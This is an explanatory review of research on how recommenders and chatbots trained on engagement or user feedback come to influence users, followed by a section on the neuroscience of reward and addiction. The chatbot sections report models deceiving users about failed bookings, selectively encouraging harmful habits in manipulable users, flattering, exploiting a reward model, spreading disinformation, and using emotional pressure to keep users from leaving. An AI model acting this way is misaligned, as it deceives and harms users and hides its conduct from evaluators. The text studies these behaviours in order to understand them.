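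A learner can have an incentive of this kind and still behave as though it weren't there, for example because training never connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's clicks. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the engineers don't change the score the learner is trained to maximize.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point, much like using one recommendation to make a user easier to please next time. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But each learner was trained to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect every time.

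On their own, the learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts how fast they learn. A learner that has recently cooperated tends to have a higher reward when ranked, so it gets copied. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often ended up cooperating.

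This also happened without selection when Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, and set it to consider only the immediate reward. From a specially chosen starting point, 10 of 30 learners ended up mostly cooperating. Each learner usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation and looked more rewarding than it was.

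The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Recommenders that went through selection became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Compared with equally accurate recommenders that had not gone through selection, they had changed their users more when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below.

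Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, in which learners keep moving between copies of the environment. If a learner works to change one set of users, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. This remedy worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

Repeated A/B tests have a similar structure. Engineers may train each version of a product only to predict the next click, but a version that makes its users more reliant on it still has an advantage in a test that runs for several weeks. The length of the test acts as the time horizon for optimization. This is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' results, since they don't discuss A/B tests.

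One weakness of this inference is that selection had the strongest effect when it was frequent and the population was large, whereas an A/B test may compare only a few versions, and managers can overrule the result. A company could also copy context swapping by moving users between versions every day, so that no version benefited from the changes it caused. But this would make slow harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes, harder to detect.

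### Drift without an incentive

Systems can also move their users when nothing rewards them for it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in each item as a number that can change whenever the item appears. They call the user's interests strongly degenerate if

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ → ∞ as *t* → ∞

Here μ₀ is the user's initial set of interests, μₜ is the set at step *t*, and the bars denote the distance between them. The user's interests keep moving away from where they began and don't come back.

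They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions. The system must keep showing the item. Interest must tend to rise once it is high enough and tend to fall once it is low enough, and no single step can change interest by more than a fixed amount.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps. One of them, the "oracle", was given the user's exact current interests and always showed the top five items. It took no account of later steps, yet it was the second fastest at driving interests to extremes. The fastest was a recommender built to pick the items whose appeal was changing most quickly, which also maximized clicks over the long run. Two recommenders that learned the user's tastes by trial and error were slower. Random recommendations were slowest but still caused some drift.

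The oracle had no incentive to influence users, but it still changed their preferences. It accurately showed them what they already liked, and in this model, seeing those items made users like them more. Removing every incentive to change people would therefore leave some influence.

Adding randomness often slows the drift, but can also speed it up by uncovering the items whose appeal grows fastest. Jiang and colleagues found that a more reliable remedy is to add new items quickly enough that the system never has to keep showing any item indefinitely.

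Unlike the users in this model, real people get bored, and they can also cut back. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who adjust how much they consume to keep their opinions from drifting. Those who carried on as before drifted furthest and earned the platform the most, while those who steadily consumed less returned to their original opinions. A platform that selects for engagement would therefore favour whatever keeps people from cutting back.

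### Penalizing preference shifts

If engineers could estimate how a recommender would change people, they could compare systems before releasing them and penalize unwanted changes during training. Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on simulated users.

Each user has a hidden internal state, which includes their current preferences and their expectations about what the system will show them. At each step, the recommender offers a list of items, the user chooses one, and the internal state changes. The recommender sees only the lists and the choices.

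The researchers represent the user's preferences and the chosen item as lists of numbers, *uₜ* and *xₜ*. The value of the item to the user is *xₜ* · *uₜ*, which is high when the two match. They assume they know how preferences lead to choices, with users more likely to choose items that match their preferences better. They then train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate people's preferences and predict how those preferences would develop under a new recommender.

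To decide which changes are suspicious, the researchers need a baseline of "safe shifts". One option is the user's initial preferences, but people's tastes change even without a recommender. The other is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could see all the content and choose freely. Since no such person exists, they use the preferences that users would develop if the recommendations were random.

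They measure the distance from either baseline as

*D* = Σ E[*xₜ* · *uₜ* − *xₜ* · *vₜ*]

where *vₜ* is what the user's preferences would have been under the baseline and E is an average over chance. Suppose someone values a video at 0.9 after months of using a feed, but would have valued the same video at 0.2 under the baseline. That video adds 0.7 to the distance. A large total means that people like what they are choosing mainly because their preferences have moved.

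The penalized systems had to maximize the sum of three values, each with equal weight. These were the value of the chosen items under users' current preferences (engagement), under their initial preferences, and under their natural preferences. All the users began with similar tastes. In two regions of the space of possible tastes, people chose more predictably, so a system could raise engagement by moving them there. The results were as follows:

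| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did 35% worse on the sum than the short-sighted recommender, which did 40% worse than penalized reinforcement learning. But ordinary reinforcement learning did best on engagement, so a company that chose between these systems by engagement alone would release the one that did worst on the sum.

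The distance from natural preferences was 8.58 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 3.70 for the short-sighted recommender and 0.71 for penalized reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary distance, this measure can be negative. Measured from initial preferences, the penalized reinforcement-learning system scored −0.93, which means that its users' choices suited their initial preferences slightly better than their new ones.

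Penalized reinforcement learning unsurprisingly scored highest on the sum, since it was trained to maximize it. The result shows that a system can learn to respect the baselines, but not whether the baselines capture what is good for people. The penalty also cut engagement by about 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree.

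Their test of the neural network is more encouraging for anyone who wants to audit a recommender. They trained an ordinary and a penalized reinforcement-learning system using only the network's predictions, then compared the network's estimates with the simulated users' true preferences. The network ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the ordinary system's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor would therefore have noticed the problem but underestimated it.

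Jiang and colleagues' work implies a weakness in the random baseline. If random recommendations also move people, the "natural" preferences already include some influence from the feed. The penalty also discourages changes that people might welcome, such as learning to enjoy jazz because a recommender kept suggesting it. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

### From simulated users to real platforms

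The main objection to this research is that most of it uses simulated people, and the researchers decided how those people would change. Krueger and colleagues wrote the rule that seeing an article makes people more interested in similar ones. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. These studies show that if people respond in certain ways, ordinary training can exploit those responses, but not how strongly real people respond or whether a real system could detect the benefit in noisy data.

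Some simulations use effects that researchers have measured in people. Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), describes an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh that drew on a 2018 study of social media users, which found that seeing opposing political views could make people more polarized. Evans and Kasirzadeh gave simulated users the same tendency, and a simple Q-learning recommender learned to exploit it. This makes the assumption about people more realistic, although the recommender and its users were still simulated. Sparr says the thesis does not aim to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

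Evidence from a working platform supports part of the argument. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a temporary campaign, part of a content moderation effort meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did on the platform. The recommender learned from their behaviour and changed the mix of content in their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended.

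This is good evidence that a feedback loop can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting change in what a platform shows people. It doesn't establish an influence incentive, because the campaign caused the initial change and the recommender then adapted to it. People's underlying preferences may not have changed. The study suggests that platforms could use such campaigns to discover preferences their users already have, and engagement would rise in that case too.

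## How chatbots learn to hold on to users

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a recommender chooses among existing videos, songs or articles. Training can therefore change anything about a chatbot's replies, including how warm they are and what they say when someone tries to leave. Most evidence on incentives to influence users comes from simulated feeds, but several companies have described how they train chatbots on the behaviour of real users.

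### One training cycle at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the language model that writes replies for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025 and released the last eight after the product's public launch.

A cycle begins when a version goes live. Meta logs its conversations, filters out unsafe or identifying material and takes a varied sample. Trained annotators read each conversation, compare two possible next replies and pick the more engaging one. Nobody can annotate every reply the model might write, so the engineers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. It gives each reply a score. If one reply scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that annotators will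 prefer it is

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a one-point lead it is about 73%.

Users contribute too, mostly without knowing it. The engineers trained other models to predict how users would react to a reply, and found two reactions reliable enough to help choose training examples: a thumbs-up, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

Next, existing models write several replies to each sampled conversation. The engineers keep the highest-scoring reply, if it scores well enough, and train the new model to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies even more likely. Finally, the new version goes through safety checks and a seven-day A/B test, which measures how regularly people use the chatbots and, among those who do, how much they use them. Once Meta releases the new version, its conversations supply the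 data for the next cycle.

Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount of use.

The reinforcement learning in Meta's cycle scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't reward a reply for bringing someone back later in the week. The week-long A/B test does count those return visits, so the cycle is a real example of selection among short-sighted learners, but the selection is weak because Meta released only eight versions.

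The twelfth version of the model learned to exploit its reward model's mistakes. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but users came back about as regularly as before and used the chatbots 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

They could catch this error by comparing the predictions with real engagement, but they had no similar check on engagement itself. The main response measures they list, such as length, emoji, needless refusals and preachy tone, would not get worse if people started using the chatbots more than was good for them.

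### Longer chats and returning users

Chai Research, which runs an app for talking to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, published a simpler method three years earlier. The method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) left the chat model unchanged. The chat model generated four replies to each message, and a reward model selected which one to send.

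They trained three reward models on past conversations. One predicted whether the user would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the last whether both would happen. Over 30 days, they compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users asked to replace | Users still active on day 30 |
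|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept the conversation going made conversations much longer, but choosing replies that people accepted raised retention twice as much. This suggests that many users came back because the replies were better, and that a company may not need to trap people in long sessions to keep them.

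High user retention doesn't rule out dependence, meaning continued use that is hard to stop and makes the user lose something they care about. Someone still using the app on day 30 counts as retained whether they enjoy it or wish they could delete it. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* page nevertheless describes the company's model development as "optimizing for user retention".

### How a thumbs-up tipped GPT-4o into flattery

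General-purpose assistants must meet more requirements than companion chatbots. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's written rules, and is liked by users. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

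A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply overtakes the honest one when approval counts for more than a third of the total, so at lower weights the new signal might seem harmless.

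OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's release checks did not test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate its research on emotional reliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

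OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That change should reduce flattery that people tire of, but not dependence if the company measures satisfaction by how many people come back.

### What simulated users taught a small model

OpenAI had other reward signals and withdrew its update within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if training continued on user ratings. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

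In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users might. The researchers then trained the model to write more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from single replies marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data, since users rarely compare two replies side by side.

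The model learned something different in each of four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To report a successful booking, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
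| Politics | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

Because it is unrealistic to assume that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to drink, Williams and colleagues made most users respond well to good advice and varied the share who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to identify them from their background details. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, those details suggested that the manipulable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed this hint.

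The model learned to target particular users without anyone programming it to, because it scored highest by encouraging only the 2% who rewarded it for doing so. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%.

This makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are manipulable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with such users, and a standard test might include none. After training with that share of manipulable users, the model scored no differently on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before.

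Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The model still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting almost as much as before, but it scored better on the public tests, so anyone relying on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to flag this as harmful, so filtering removed the obvious cases and left the subtle ones to spread, much as weeding favours weeds that resemble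 the crop.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided what simulated users would reward. In the advice setting, for example, users who tried the harmful activity had a good experience and then gave better ratings, a setup the researchers call unrealistic. Real ratings are also noisier, and companies don't normally train on them alone. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits people who reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many users of a real product would reward them.

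The study by Williams and colleagues also doesn't demonstrate a lasting shift in users' preferences. Each conversation lasted one or two exchanges, and the model learned to exploit how users already gave feedback, so the researchers call this "feedback gaming." When they tried training over as many as ten exchanges, which would allow slower forms of influence, the training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

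### Competing for an audience

A rival's success might also push companies to accept methods they would otherwise reject. El and Zou (2025) studied this pressure in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media.

The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, explained what they thought and chose one. In the more successful of two training methods, the model learned both to imitate the winning message and to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for harmful content, with these results:

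| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
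| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A social media post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the change from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. That is a serious increase from a low starting point, but most of the other increases were much smaller, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. False claims may not have been what won people over, since Qwen made more of them in its sales pitches and gained almost nothing.

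El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So training on simulated customers can produce text that appeals to real ones. But this test measured the appeal of whole descriptions and didn't establish that the false ones sold better.

### When users say goodbye

Unlike people closing a feed, chatbot users sometimes say goodbye, so a company can tell exactly when it is about to lose their attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations.

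To see how companion apps respond, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. The researchers counted the share of answers that used emotional pressure:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish: 0%

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation. These figures come from short, friendly chats in which software played the user, so real users may get such answers more or less often.

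The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, sent a goodbye when told to, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. Jessie answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five tactics from the apps:

| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
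|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hint at something still to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

Another 3% of the apps' manipulative answers ignored the goodbye altogether, which the experiment didn't test.

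Every tactic kept people longer. Anger helped explain the extra messages under all five, and curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite, as though they didn't want to hurt Jessie's feelings.

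The participants were paid and said goodbye when instructed, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who needs to sleep. The extra time was also short. In a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. A tactic can therefore lengthen a session and still lose the user. Similarly, the reward model that lengthened conversations most at Chai improved retention least.

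The audit can't establish that engagement optimization taught the apps these answers. They may also come from fiction that the companions imitate, or from instructions written by whoever created the character. Two of the results don't fit well with finely tuned optimization. Chai, which has published its method of training for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. The most common tactic was also one of the least effective. An app that had optimized its goodbyes to keep users longer would presumably hint at secrets far more often, since that tactic worked better.

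Such answers count as dark patterns, a term designers use for interfaces that mislead or pressure people. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to manipulative or deceptive conversation, whether a company designed it or it emerged from training. Its categories include influence on beliefs, engagement and decisions; attempts to get private information; and replies that hide where a claim came from.

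In one study, 34 people compared pairs of replies, one with a dark pattern and one without. Participants readily noticed sexual role-play, commercial bias and false authority. They often missed or excused flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which look like normal chatbot behavior, and a few preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting or convenient. Users who approve of a dark pattern won't report it, and their positive ratings may train the model to use it again.

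### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

How often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work are separate questions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health.

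The researchers told the model to argue for one side of a choice. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For others, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's opinions or their willingness to sign a petition or donate. In the other two subjects, instructions to manipulate made the model more effective on some measures, such as changing people's minds about a health supplement.

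Among the techniques, attacks on an opposing group were associated with more change in people's beliefs, and appeals to guilt and fear with less. Such appeals may put people off, but the model may also have used them when someone was already resisting.

This experiment studied changing people's minds rather than keeping them in a conversation, and the researchers leave companionship to future work. Still, its results are a reason not to rank apps only by their rate of manipulative goodbyes. PolyBuzz used emotional pressure four times as often as Chai, but we can't tell from that which app keeps its users longer.

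### Useful or just hard to leave?

The best defence of training on user feedback is that people mostly approve of what helps them. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company that ignored feedback would miss many ordinary faults. At Meta, the share of chatbot replies that broke the instructions set by a character's creator fell from 26.6% to 5.8% while engagement rose.

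This defence works for the average reply but fails when a reply feels good and does harm, and the rating can't identify those cases. The simulated traveller who was told that a booking had succeeded gave a good rating because the problem had not yet become apparent. Asked again at the airport, the traveller would have answered differently. Delayed ratings are better evidence of usefulness than immediate ones, although they could still miss harm that a person never notices or has come to accept.

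The measures that companies have described don't clearly show whether people keep using a chatbot because it is useful or because it is hard to leave, since either kind of chatbot could do well on all of them. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Meta measures how regularly and how much people use its chatbots, and Chai measures conversation length and retention.

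A company could learn more by recording what people came to do and whether they managed it. If a new version increases time spent, but people don't get more done or say afterwards that they wanted the extra time, it is probably retaining them without being more useful. For companion apps, where conversation may be the whole purpose, the company could give a random group of users ordinary farewells and ask all users a month later whether they were using the app as much as they wanted to. It would also need to report results separately for its heaviest users, because an average could hide what happens to a group as small as Williams and colleagues' 2%.

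The clearest evidence would come from cases where helping people leads them to use the chatbot less. Suppose a lonely person asks a companion chatbot for help making friends, succeeds, and then talks to it half as often. A company that judges versions by usefulness would keep the version that led to this outcome more often, while a company that judges them by retention would reject it.

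## What reward learning and habit do in the user

People may return to a product because they expect to enjoy it, because a notification set off an urge, or because they opened the app without thinking. Researchers who study learning and addiction can sometimes distinguish these causes, but most of their evidence comes from rats, monkeys and people who take drugs, and some of it applies poorly to phones and chatbots.

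### Learning from surprise

Reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, drives learning. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, illustrates it with a soda machine. Someone who pays for one soda and gets two will be more eager to use the machine again, and someone who gets none will be less eager. If one soda comes out, as expected, the buyer learns nothing but still enjoys the drink.

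The standard formula is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here δ is the error and *r* is the reward that has just arrived. *V*(now) is the future reward the learner expected from the situation they were in, and *V*(next) is what they expect from the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects the old expectation by a fraction α of the error:

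*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + αδ

Suppose a reward of 1 arrives every time, nothing follows it, and the learner starts by expecting nothing. If α is 0.5, the errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, shrinking towards zero as the expectation approaches 1.

Now suppose the same reward arrives half the time, at random. With a small α, the expectation settles close to 0.5, so each reward produces an error of about +0.5 and each missing reward an error of about −0.5. These errors continue indefinitely because the user can't learn to predict a random outcome.

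People often compare social media feeds to slot machines because most checks turn up little and a few turn up something good. The prediction errors from such unpredictable rewards cancel out on average, so a learner values a reward that arrives half the time half as much as a certain one. If prediction errors alone determined what people prefer, they would choose an app that pleased them every time.

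Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, may play a part in how people respond to uncertain rewards. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014) describes an experiment in which two monkeys saw signals indicating different chances of a reward. Their dopamine neurons kept firing while they waited, and fired most when the chance was 50%. In a brain-imaging study of 18 people with gambling disorder, dopamine release was also highest in those whose results were most uncertain. The researchers didn't find this pattern in 16 healthy people.

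This might help explain the appeal of gambling, but the monkeys licked more in anticipation as the reward became more likely. The extra dopamine at a 50% chance of reward evidently didn't make them more eager than a certain reward did. Linnet also notes that a response to uncertainty doesn't explain why some gamblers become addicted and others don't.

The formula also explains the pull of a notification. Suppose a chime sounds at unpredictable moments and a message worth 1 always follows. Just before the chime, the phone's owner expects almost nothing, so the chime produces an error of nearly 1 even though it isn't a reward. The message then produces no error. Wolfram Schultz's team found the same shift in animals' dopamine cells. The cells first responded to a surprising reward, then to a cue once it reliably predicted the reward.

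### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They recall that they, like most researchers, once took dopamine's response to rewards as evidence that it produced pleasure, until experiments with rats changed their minds.

Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can tell from a rat's face whether it likes a taste. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related brain areas never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. Yet when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as usual.

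Extra dopamine activity had the opposite effect. As Linnet reports, Wyvell and Berridge taught rats to press a lever for a reward and, in separate sessions, to associate a tone with a reward. They then injected amphetamine into a reward area of some rats' brains. When the tone sounded, these rats pressed the lever more than rats injected with salt water, but they showed no more facial signs of enjoying sugar.

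The human evidence is less direct but consistent with this. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who had become apathetic about rewards still gave milkshakes normal ratings. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

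Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes a similar gap in people who don't use drugs. Researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for participants to notice. Thirsty participants who were shown happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and were willing to pay more for it, although their reported mood hadn't changed.

Robinson and Berridge think addiction occurs when repeated drug use makes a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues. The person wants the drug more and more without liking it any more than before. This stronger reaction can last for years after the person stops using the drug, which would explain relapses long after withdrawal has ended. They don't expect this to happen to everyone, and note that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

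Some researchers doubt that the division between wanting and liking is correct or complete. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls it only "apparent". In his theory, the same brain systems define a reward both when someone is working for it and when they receive it. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) accepts that wanting grows, but argues that the theory separating wanting from liking neglects whatever normally restrains wanting when a search for drugs is frustrating.

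If the distinction between wanting and liking holds for software, a notification could make someone want to open an app more without making them enjoy it more. There is some evidence for the distinction in behaviour that involves no drug. In *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* (2024), people with compulsive sexual behaviour reported more wanting than others in response to sexual material, but no more liking. This doesn't show that the behaviour caused the wanting, since people who want sex more intensely may be more likely to develop the problem. Some trials with AI users now measure wanting and liking separately.

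### When an action no longer needs a goal

People also open apps out of habit, without wanting anything in particular, whereas a goal-directed action depends on what the person expects to get from it.

Psychologists use a devaluation test to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. In Redish's example, a rat learns to press a lever for cheese. The experimenters then pair cheese with a drug that causes nausea and return the rat to the lever. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so to get cheese, but continues if the lever itself now triggers the pressing, because a habit doesn't depend on whether the rat still wants cheese. Rats with little training usually stop, and rats with a lot of training usually continue.

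Jimena, the Netflix subscriber, put on a show for company while she ate lunch. To test whether this was a habit, a friend could join her for lunch every day for a week. If she still put the show on when she already had company, her viewing might be a habit. The test would be rough, because the friend's presence would also change the setting that might trigger the habit, and the two of them might put the show on because they enjoy it.

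Robinson and Berridge object more generally that the test rules out only one explanation. An animal that keeps pressing is not acting on the current value of the outcome, but the cause could be habit or intense wanting set off by a cue. Cocaine may well produce both, as the title of *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation and Induces Habitual Control in Rats* suggests. In one of the paper's experiments, rats that had received cocaine pressed a lever more when they encountered a cue for reward, while untreated rats barely responded to the cue.

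They also doubt that habit can explain addiction. They cite the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's story of telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, only for the visitor to point out that Guthrie was smoking at that moment. His habit had taken over because he wasn't paying attention. But people with an addiction also raise money, find a dealer and negotiate, often in new circumstances, which no fixed routine could do. Similarly, unlocking a phone while waiting for a lift may be a habit, but inventing an excuse to leave dinner and check it is not.

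### A drug that learning can't catch up with

The errors in ordinary reward learning either shrink or cancel out. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug prevented this. Dopamine seems to carry the prediction error, and cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the user expected. He therefore added a term *D* for the drug's own effect:

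δ = max{*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now) + *D*, *D*}

The error can never fall below *D*, so the brain treats every dose as better than expected, however many came before.

In Redish's simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a *D* of only 0.025. If α is 0.1 and nothing follows the dose, the expectation first climbs to about 1, as it would for food. Each dose after that adds 0.1 × 0.025, or 0.0025, so 400 more doses raise the expectation from 1 to 2, and it keeps rising.

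In the model, a drug user becomes less sensitive to price with experience, because the same price looks smaller beside the drug's growing value. The user can still choose an alternative, such as money, if it is large enough. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value would grow without limit in a real brain. When he made dopamine slightly less effective with each dose, the results were similar but the values stayed finite.

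Researchers have tested the model using an effect called blocking. If animals have already learned that a tone predicts food, and researchers then add a light to the tone, the animals learn little about the light. The food is no longer a surprise, so it produces no prediction error to learn from. If a drug always produces an error, animals given the drug in place of food should still learn about the light.

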